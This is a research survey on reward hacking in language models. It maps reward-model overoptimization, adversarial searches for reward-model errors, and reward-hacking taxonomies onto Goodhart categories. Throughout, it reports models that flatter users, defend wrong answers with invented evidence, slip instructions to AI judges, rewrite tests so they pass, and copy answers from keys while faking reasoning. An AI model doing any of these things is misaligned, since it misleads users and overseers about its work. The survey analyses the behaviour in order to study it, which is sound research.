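The city that measures speed only on highways is an example of causal Goodhart. Highways and local streets are normally both clear when few people are driving, so the hours with the fastest highways would mostly be hours when local streets are clear too. The failure appears only when a controller speeds up the highways by holding cars back on local streets.

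Other scope errors can produce regressional Goodhart. Suppose the city measures traffic on a random fifth of its roads each day and looks for the best day of the year. The winning day probably had good traffic, but the city probably also happened to measure some of its clearer roads that day. Measuring more roads would reduce this error.

Both mechanisms can arise when a model is trained to write code. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a faulty reward that is given to programs that pass only some of a problem's tests, when the intent is for programs to pass them all. If a developer chooses among finished programs by their results on three of ten tests, some of the chosen programs will fail the other seven, and the error is regressional. If training teaches the model to recognize those three tests and return the expected outputs, the failure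 is causal, because the score rises without the program getting better.

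## Exploits of learned reward models

Pan and colleagues built the faults into their rewards, so they knew what was wrong with each one. A reward model learns its scores from examples, so nobody knows in advance where its mistakes are. Amodei and colleagues listed this among the problems of abstract rewards in 2016. Researchers have since measured how much damage these mistakes do and disagreed about which Goodhart category they belong to.

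### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

A developer has a language model write pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. The reward model then learns to predict those choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the usual assumption, which is that the chance of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

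chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If answer 1 leads by 1 point, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer it, and if it leads by 2 points, that 88% will.

There are two common ways to optimize against the finished reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

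KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far either method has moved the answers away from those of the original model. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimized one gives it with probability P(x), then:

KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

For example, if the original model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the optimized model always gives it, the KL distance is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 when n is 1, about 1.4 when n is 10 and about 5.9 when n is 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often lower the reward by a penalty that grows with KL distance, hoping to keep the answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are more reliable.

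### The gold model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its scores as the true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.

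They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top-scoring answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, though, and the rise and fall is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

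Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method, using d for the square root of the KL distance. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The last row uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.5, to show the shapes of the curves. The fitted values differ between the two methods.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
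| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α² / 4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |
| Example | Peak of 0.5 at d = 1 | Peak of 1.36 at d = 2.72 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because it has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

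Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

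Reinforcement learning used much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods, because training can change a model's answers in ways that affect neither score. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike.

### How the paper assigns the Goodhart categories

Gao and colleagues match parts of their curves with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories:

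- *Regressional.* The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. The gold score starts with a lower slope, α, and they attribute the difference between the slopes to noise.
- *Extremal.* The β term pulls the gold score down as the answers move away from those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.
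- *Causal.* These effects would look like regressional ones in the curves.
- *Adversarial.* This would require a language model that actively manipulates the proxy, and they didn't expect that from models as weak as theirs.

For the regressional part they prove a formula. Let X be the true score and Z the noise, so that the proxy score is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both normally distributed, then:

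expected true score = mean of X + (proxy score − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the true score and the noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 4 × 1/2 = 2, because on average half of its proxy score is noise. If the noise has a variance of 3, the expected true score is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

The fraction at the end of the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true score. With equal variances, a proxy score of 4 predicts a true score of 2, and a proxy score of 8 predicts 4. Noise of this kind can flatten the curve but can't turn it downwards. Since the gold score did turn down, either the noise had a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism was at work. The researchers expect that extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible.

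This is a plausible reading of the curves, but α and β are only fitted parameters, and nobody measured the noise or the distance from the training data separately. The best-of-n results give some evidence against a causal explanation, because causal Goodhart requires an intervention and best-of-n only selects among finished answers. The gold score also fell under best-of-n, and in a similar way, so most of the fall probably didn't depend on an intervention.

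The mapping also implies that fresh labels reduce the extremal loss, because they cover the region the answers have moved into, but not the regressional loss in α. Suppose developers split the training into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on the latest answers before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up to d, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gold score β × d × log k higher than a single round of distance d would. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round of distance 4 ends with a gold score of 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 end with 4. The formula must fail for very short rounds, since the gain would otherwise grow without limit as k increases.

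The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment also can't include mistakes by human raters, like when the evaluators thought a robot hand was holding a ball.

### When noise alone makes the true score fall

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied noise that isn't normally distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for higher and higher proxy scores eventually brings average true quality back to where it started. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average true quality keeps rising.

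A rare glitch can imitate a heavy tail. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a reward model measures it perfectly, except that it adds 100 points to one answer in every 1,000 at random. The table shows the average true quality of the answers that reach a given score:

| Minimum score | Without the glitch | With the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
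| 2 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 0.13 |

At a minimum score of 4, about 97% of the remaining answers are glitches, and their quality is only average. Quality has risen and then fallen, but this is still regressional Goodhart, because the glitch affects good and bad answers equally and the relation between score and quality never changed. A downturn alone therefore doesn't prove extremal Goodhart.

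However, independent noise can't push the average below its starting point. A good answer needs less luck than a bad one to reach a given score, so the selected answers are always at least as good on average as the whole pool. If stronger selection makes the answers worse than the original model's, something other than independent noise must be involved. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted do eventually drop below the starting score, although they may not be reliable that far out.

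Heavy tails also make a KL penalty much less useful. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a score of a million once in 100,000 tries. A policy that gives this answer once in 10,000 tries has an average score 90 points higher, even if its other answers are no better. Its KL distance from the original model is less than 0.001, so the penalty is very small.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text strings with especially high scores. The best string they found was so unlikely under the original language model that outputting it just 1% of the time would create a KL distance of about 13 from that model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million answers to reach the same KL distance.

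Their theorem implies that the true score shouldn't fall when noise is light-tailed and independent. They suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies weren't independent of quality. For example, errors might be larger for mediocre answers, so that the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors in their favor instead of to excellent ones. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

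### Later work on the rise and fall

Direct preference optimization and similar methods have no separate reward model. They train the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. As KL distance increased, quality again rose and then fell. When the limit on KL distance was loose, some models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

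Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in d was about as accurate. These methods learn from a fixed set of answers and don't search for new ones that a reward model would overrate, so a rise and fall can evidently happen without such a search.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. This "winner's curse" is regressional Goodhart. It explains why the chosen answer is worse than its score suggests, but if the noise in the scores is normally distributed, it doesn't explain why choosing from more answers should make the result worse.

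One of their own experiments has a better explanation. They built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. This is extremal Goodhart with a change of regime. If the faulty region is the top 5%, a single random answer has a 5% chance of landing in it, but the best of 14 has a 51% chance and the best of 50 has a 92% chance. True quality therefore rises while the number of sampled answers is small and falls once most of the selected answers come from the faulty region.

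They also saw a rise and fall with some small reward models they trained on preference data. Their remedy is to choose among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the experiment with the faulty top 5%, this gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The developer needs some true ratings to set the odds.

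A scaling law from September 2026 adds the amount of preference data. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the original model can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reason is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't help more than knowing the best of 2M draws, and the best of N normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log N).

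If p is 1, the limit is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 37%. With 600 comparisons, there is no point in allowing a KL distance much above 7.

The test of the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best true score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation (R² = 0.992), but a fit to plain log M accounted for 99.0%. The difference wasn't statistically significant for that proxy, though it was for the two larger ones. The experiments only involved selecting or reweighting answers that a model had already written, not training a language model by reinforcement learning.

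The limit in Aouad and colleagues' formula levels off as K grows but never decreases. A developer can use it to work out how much improvement the data can support, but the fall in the true score after its peak must come from another mechanism.

### Out-of-distribution answers and adversarial examples

A terrible answer that a reward model scores highly looks like an extremal failure if it is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything that people rated. But it may also be an adversarial example, an answer that a person or program constructed to make the reward model misjudge it. Adversarial examples can be very close to the training data, and replacing one word of an ordinary answer may be enough to create one.

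Part of the confusion comes from the word "adversarial". An adversarial example is a kind of input, and a search program can find one by trying thousands of edits and keeping those that raise the score. The program has no goals of its own. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent who does have goals, like the spammer who wants to get past a filter. (Gao and colleagues' use of the word fits this only if a trained model counts as a second agent.)

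The table gives an invented example of each combination, for a reward model that grades essays:

| | Search program | Student who wants a good grade |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the rated essays | Swaps a word for a synonym | Adds a phrase that the model overrates |
| Far from the rated essays | Produces gibberish | Hands in gibberish |

Both of the student's tricks are adversarial Goodhart. Both cases of gibberish are extremal Goodhart if the model grades ordinary essays accurately. The synonym swap, like the failure of the reward model that overrates length, is regressional if the program only picks among finished paraphrases and causal if the program edits the essay itself. It is neither adversarial nor extremal Goodhart, even though it is an adversarial example.

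#### What searches for errors have found

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared ordinary overtraining with a search aimed directly at errors. For the search, they trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored badly. They counted a severe failure when an answer had an above-average score from the target model, but a score from the gold model at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. These are the results on test prompts:

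| Method | Target model prefers the worse answer | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training three times too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Swapping in synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Search aimed at errors | 100% | 100% |

The overtrained model often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The search also found failures in three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of those failures. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another overlooked gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

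These results are weak evidence that severe failures lie far from the training data and that small edits cause only mild ones, because the methods made both findings likely. Swapping synonyms can hardly turn a good answer into a terrible one, so small edits were unlikely to meet the standard for a severe failure. The search also favored answers on which two reward models disagreed, and Bukharin and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that an answer is out of distribution, so the answers it found were bound to look unusual by that measure.

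The researchers then retrained the reward model with about 1,000 of these answers added to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Language models could also train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality dropped. Targeted search and ordinary training therefore seem to find some of the same errors, though ordinary training reaches the severe ones much less often.

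#### Measuring the distance

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how unusual hacked answers are. They trained a reward model to compress each answer into a short internal description that keeps only what helps predict people's preferences. They calculated how far each description was from those of the original model's answers, allowing for how much ordinary answers vary. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked were clear outliers, while other answers from the same trained models were not.

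This is good support for the extremal reading. The important limitation is that Miao and colleagues didn't see the same pattern inside standard reward models. An answer can therefore be far from ordinary answers by one description and close to them by another, so "out of distribution" means little unless the description is specified.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that meaningless strings produced by optimization can score higher than good answers. Random strings score very low, so being unusual isn't enough to get a high score.

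A fairer comparison would match the hacked answers with answers that are equally far from the rated ones but that nobody optimized for a high score. Researchers could choose the measure of distance in advance, and people would then rate both groups. If the reward model overrates both about equally, its scores are unreliable throughout that region, and "extremal" is a useful label for the failure. If it overrates only the optimized answers, those answers exploit rare errors in a region where the scores are mostly sound, and "adversarial example" is the more informative label. Miao and colleagues' result is a reason to repeat the comparison with several measures of distance.

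Researchers could also train several reward models on the same data with different random starting points. An error that appears in all of them probably comes from the data, while an error in only one is a quirk of that model. Bukharin and colleagues found that errors in one leading reward model rarely carried over to others. However, those models differed in size and underlying language model as well as starting point, and the search deliberately looked for answers on which two models disagreed.

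Neither comparison would detect adversarial Goodhart, because a model with its own goals could exploit the same errors as a search program. To detect it, researchers would have to check whether the language model still seeks high scores when they no longer affect its training. Africa and Ting's experiment had a condition like this, in which models graded their own work but the grade didn't count.

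## Taxonomies of reward hacking in language-model training

Language-model training has three common sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's choices combines many judgments about accuracy, tone and usefulness into one score, so anything that reliably pleased the raters can earn reward. Some developers replace the raters with another language model, which costs less but misses any flaws that model overlooks. Others use a program that checks the result, such as a set of tests for code or an answer key for mathematics. Flattery doesn't work on such a program, but the program usually checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

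Since 2023, researchers have proposed several taxonomies of problems with the rewards used to train language models. Most use different criteria, so the same failure can have a label in each.

### Where in training the problem starts

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the problems of RLHF by the step at which they arise: collecting human feedback, training the reward model or training the policy. A smaller group arises from training the reward model and the policy together. The paper also classes each problem as tractable, if better methods could solve it within RLHF, or fundamental, if a full solution would need a different approach.

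The human-feedback problems alone fall into several Goodhart categories. Tired raters make mistakes, so picking the highest-rated answers also picks some that were rated highly by luck, which is regressional. The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the ball is also a human-feedback problem, because the raters saw only a flat image, and it is causal. A malicious rater could prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, which is adversarial, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

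Some of the problems these taxonomies list aren't Goodhart failures. Suppose type A answers are worth 1, and raters always see this. Raters value type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook what is good about them and judge them worthless. Type A then wins 60% of the comparisons, even though type B is worth at least 4 on average. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks the two types wrongly from the start, so optimization doesn't cause the error.

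Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, appears under both human feedback and the policy. This makes sense in a scheme organized by training step, because sycophancy requires both a rater who likes it and a policy that learns to produce it.

### Three rewards instead of two

Weng (2024), in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a review on her blog Lil'Log, divides reward hacking into two types, one in which the environment or goal is badly specified and one in which the model tampers with the reward mechanism. She also lists Garrabrant's four categories and the sources of reward hacking from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but she doesn't match the categories to the sources.

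Her account of RLHF is more useful for the comparison because it distinguishes three rewards. The gold reward is what the developer wants, the human reward is what raters with limited time approve, and the proxy reward is what the reward model predicts. A model can therefore exploit the raters' mistakes or the reward model's.

Weng describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people approved more of a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems after RLHF, though the answers weren't necessarily more correct. Between 70% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors than before. The trained model was better at defending wrong answers, for example by cherry-picking or inventing evidence. This is causal Goodhart, because a convincing defense is normally a sign of a correct answer, and training taught the model to write convincing defenses without making its answers correct.

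### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey that a group at Fudan University published in April 2026, proposes a common explanation. Let z stand for all the features that matter in an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. Then:

- true objective = f(z)
- evaluator's score = C(z)

C is a "compression" that loses information, so answers of different quality can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a made-up one might both earn full marks. According to the hypothesis, reward hacking results from three forces: compression creates blind spots, optimization pushes the model into them because high scores are easier to get there, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other in ways that often preserve the blind spots.

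Giving guessed and worked-out answers the same score doesn't by itself cause reward hacking. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct final answer, and a model gets 60% of problems right by working through them. Training favors guessing from the wording if that gets 70% right, but favors working through the problems if guessing gets only 50% right.

C fails because it ignores or reorders differences that affect the true objective f(z). A city that gives acceleration too little weight in its traffic reward reorders these differences without leaving anything out. Compression into a single number can't be the whole fault either, because f(z) is also a single number. The hypothesis is a reasonable way to organize cases, but it is hard to think of a reward hack that would count against it.

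The survey sorts exploits into four levels by what the model exploits. The Goodhart labels in the last column are not part of the survey:

| Level | What the model exploits | Example | Goodhart category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Pads an answer with repetition | Causal or extremal |
| Representation | The evaluator can't see how the model got its answer | Guesses, then writes a plausible derivation | Causal, or none if only the answer matters |
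| Evaluator | Weaknesses of a particular judge | Slips instructions to an AI judge into its answer | Causal, and adversarial if the model has its own goals |
| Environment | Tests, logs, tools or cameras | Rewrites a test so that it always passes | Causal |

#### Padding and flattery

Padding and flattery are the main examples at the feature level. The Fudan survey cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that answers got steadily longer during training and that length accounted for much of the measured improvement.

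Which Goodhart category padding falls into depends on why raters preferred long answers. It is causal Goodhart if length was only a by-product of thoroughness, and extremal Goodhart if extra explanation helped up to a point that the model has passed.

Flattery can be causal in a similar way. Suppose users give their opinions on 100 yes-or-no questions and are right about 80 of them. A model that ignores these opinions answers 90% of the questions correctly, whether the user is right or wrong:

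| Model's answer | Number | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 74 | 72 | 97% |
| Disagrees with the user | 26 | 18 | 69% |

An answer that agrees with the user is more likely to be correct here, so a reward model could easily learn to reward agreement. But a model trained to agree every time gets only 80 answers right, down from 90. This is causal Goodhart with a shared cause, because the truth influences both the user's opinion and the model's answer. Selecting only the 74 answers that already agreed would still work, since 97% of them are correct.

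Raters may also like agreement for its own sake, even when the user is wrong. This is also causal Goodhart, but more ratings help only if the raters check the facts. Weng describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which matching the user's beliefs best predicted which answers people preferred, with other features held constant. This suggests that raters like agreement itself, unless the analysis missed another feature that made those answers better.

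Flattery can also be an example of extremal Goodhart. A little encouragement may help a student revise her essay, but lavish praise gives her no reason to. If the raters had seen only mild encouragement, a reward model trained on their ratings might keep raising the score as the praise grew.

A real case from 2026 could be either causal or extremal Goodhart. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models it trained learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which spread the habit. The failure is causal if playful writing just happened to contain goblins, and extremal if an occasional goblin was charming but constant goblins were not.

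Reward models make mistakes like these even when length can't be the reason. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. In the pairs about law, policy and compliance, both answers had almost the same length on average. Across all pairs, the models preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time. Some did much worse when the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, which Liu and colleagues count as sycophantic, and one preferred the careful answer in only 21% of those pairs. However, a language model wrote many of the flawed answers on request, so the results show only that training could exploit these errors.

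Flattery falls under more than one of the survey's levels. A phrase like "you're right that" is a surface trait, but a model can also build a whole argument around the user's belief and leave out the evidence against it, which the survey calls representation-level sycophancy. According to the survey, simple penalties are likely to fix only the surface kind.

#### Reasoning, judges and tests

At the representation level, a model might take the answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. To test for this, Tutek and colleagues made models unlearn the information in a reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the step probably didn't contribute to it.

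This failure is causal Goodhart if the developer wants honest reasoning, because correct answers normally come from sound reasoning and the model gets them another way. Nothing has failed if she wants only correct answers, just as scoring a million points in Q*bert is not a failure when the developer wants only a high score.

At the evaluator level, according to the Fudan survey, the model treats its judge as something it can manipulate. AI judges have biases that a model can exploit. In experiments that Weng reviews, GPT-4 consistently favored whichever answer came first, and several models preferred their own writing. The survey describes the result as "adversarial", but adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Fooling the judge does not establish that the model has such goals, because training could have reinforced the same output without them.

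Researchers can study how models find these weaknesses by planting known biases in a judge, as in the testbed from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an experiment with eight planted biases, in which models began to exploit six after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to exploit biases that were less connected to the task. This fits trial and error, which would make these causal Goodhart failures, although a model with its own goals would also have to discover the biases before exploiting them.

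The environment level covers interference with the tests, logs or cameras that an evaluation depends on. Nearly all of this interference is causal Goodhart, like the reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues analyzed with causal influence diagrams.

The Fudan survey presents the four levels as an escalation that follows a model's growing capability. The order can't be strict, because simple algorithms with no language ability reached the environment level in the 2017 gridworlds. They learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which interfered with what the agent observed.

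In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) warn against reading their categories as a scale of severity. They combined eleven datasets, with 92,761 rows in total, and sorted the behavior into six types: style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. Padding and flattery fall under separate types here, though both are on the survey's feature level. The types can also overlap. The paper's example of deception is an agent that reads the answer to a Wordle puzzle from a file and then makes up plausible guesses, but they also count taking an answer from a key as evaluation gaming.

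### Whether the scores rise or fall

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, doesn't sort by what the model exploits. The study compares a model's answers to the same prompt at two successive points in training, and calls each comparison a transition. A reward model scores both answers, and an AI judge rates them from 1 to 10. The last column counts transitions under the most aggressive training, which had no KL penalty:

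| Reward model's score | Judge's score | Label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| No change | No change | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| One changes, the other doesn't | | Mixed | 126 |

The label "evaluator gaming" is added to these labels whenever a second AI judge's scores move in the opposite direction from the first's. Despite its name, it has little to do with the survey's evaluator level, since two judges can disagree without either being exploited.

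Across all training settings, 127 of 1,920 transitions (6.6%) counted as reward hacking. The rate was highest under aggressive training, at 37 of 256 (14.5%). Lowering the reward when the reward model was uncertain cut this to about 11%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The models were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Abahana doesn't claim that the rates apply to larger ones.

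The 14.45% figure is also weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks. Both scores changed in 120 of the 256 transitions, and the four combinations of rise and fall were about equally common. If the two scores had risen and fallen independently, about 34 transitions would have counted as reward hacking, which is close to the actual 37. The reward model and the judge didn't agree on which answers had improved, but these counts don't show that training made their scores diverge.

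Chance may also explain some of the study's success at prediction. A simple model used the scores and other measurements from before a transition to predict whether it would count as reward hacking, with an AUC of 0.821 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If an answer happens to get an unusually low reward score and an unusually high judge score, the next answer will probably get a higher reward score and a lower judge score, which counts as reward hacking even if the language model hasn't changed.

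Even with perfectly reliable scores, the scheme would detect divergence without explaining it. A model that pads its answers and a model that drifts into gibberish can both have a rising reward score and a falling judge score, though padding is a causal failure and gibberish an extremal one. In regressional Goodhart, true quality usually still rises, so the scheme would normally label these cases "stable alignment".

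The label is also wrong if the judge misses the same flaws as the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against judges that reason before grading produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure true quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that exploits of learned rewards, tests and software environments shouldn't be pooled into one rate because they are distinct mechanisms. A scheme based only on the direction of the scores can't distinguish them.

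### A bad judge or a bad rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study listed by the ICML conference in 2026, tries to identify the source of reward hacking. The AI judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that was not used in training. Because the panel and the training judge used the same rubrics, any disagreement between the panel and the judge came from how they applied them. To look for faults in the rubrics, the researchers also had the panel compare answers without them.

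The weak judge erred mostly by giving undeserved credit. On science criteria, it agreed with the panel 75.8% of the time, wrongly gave credit 19.8% of the time and wrongly withheld it 4.4% of the time. The direction of the errors matters because a model can earn extra reward only from errors in its favor.

#### Errors by the judge

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started getting credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighted by each criterion's importance:

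| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of false credits can rise even if their number doesn't. If a model gains 39 false credits and 61 real ones in one period, and 39 false and 21 real in a later one, the share rises from 39% to 65% only because real progress slowed. The better evidence of harm is that the panel's scores leveled off while the weak judge's kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

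The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by the type of mistake. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

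#### Gaps in the rubric

A strong judge didn't solve the problem. The panel usually favored the trained model's medical answers when it used the rubric, but not when it judged without it. On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on what an answer should contain, and only 8.6% on errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for required content that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help,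 so the explanation rests on a correlation. They also trained only once in each setting, and the panel consisted of AI models that may miss some of the same errors as the judges.

The split between judge errors and rubric gaps resembles Weng's three rewards, with the rubric in place of the human raters. A developer can use it to decide what to repair, but neither half fits a single Goodhart category. Suppose a criterion asks for a drug's dose and a warning, and the judge gives credit for the dose alone. Choosing among finished answers by this judge's scores produces a regressional error, while training a model to write whatever triggers the false credit produces a causal one. Exploiting a rubric gap can also be causal, as when a model adds a stock disclaimer to every answer without being more careful, or extremal, as when it adds relevant facts until the answer is too long to use.

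### Which schemes refine the Goodhart categories

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Relation to the Goodhart categories |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Step of training | Cuts across them |
| Weng | Bad specification or tampering | Tampering falls mostly within causal |
| Fudan survey | What the model exploits | Environment level falls mostly within causal, the others don't |
| Abahana | Direction of the scores | Cuts across them |
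| Rubric study | Judge or rubric at fault | Cuts across them |
| Quan and colleagues | Type and target of behavior | Reward tampering falls mostly within causal |

As with the older classifications, only the categories for tampering come close to subdividing a Goodhart category. The feature level shows why the Fudan survey's other categories don't. It includes the model that always agrees, which is causal Goodhart, but it can also include lavish praise that is extremal. Causal Goodhart, in turn, also includes a rewritten test, which belongs to the environment level.

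## Language models that cheat on tasks set in the prompt

The taxonomies of language-model training classify failures of a training reward. But people also use "reward hacking" to describe a finished model cheating on a user's task, for example by writing code that recognizes the user's tests instead of solving the problem. The model is no longer being trained at that point, so passing the tests earns it no reward.

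### Two meanings of reward hacking

The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two meanings of the term. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behavior that scores well under the reward function but that the developers didn't want to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. The proxy in task gaming is a check the model is aware of, such as a set of tests, and the true objective is the user's.

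A model can exploit a faulty reward in training without cheating on a task set in the prompt, and the reverse is also possible. A reward model might overvalue the word "genuinely", so that the language model trained on it uses the word far too often, even though there is no task to cheat on. Conversely, researchers have made a model cheat on tests more often by training it only on honest solutions. Both happen when a developer rewards a model for passing tests, the model learns to rig them, and it later rigs a user's tests too.

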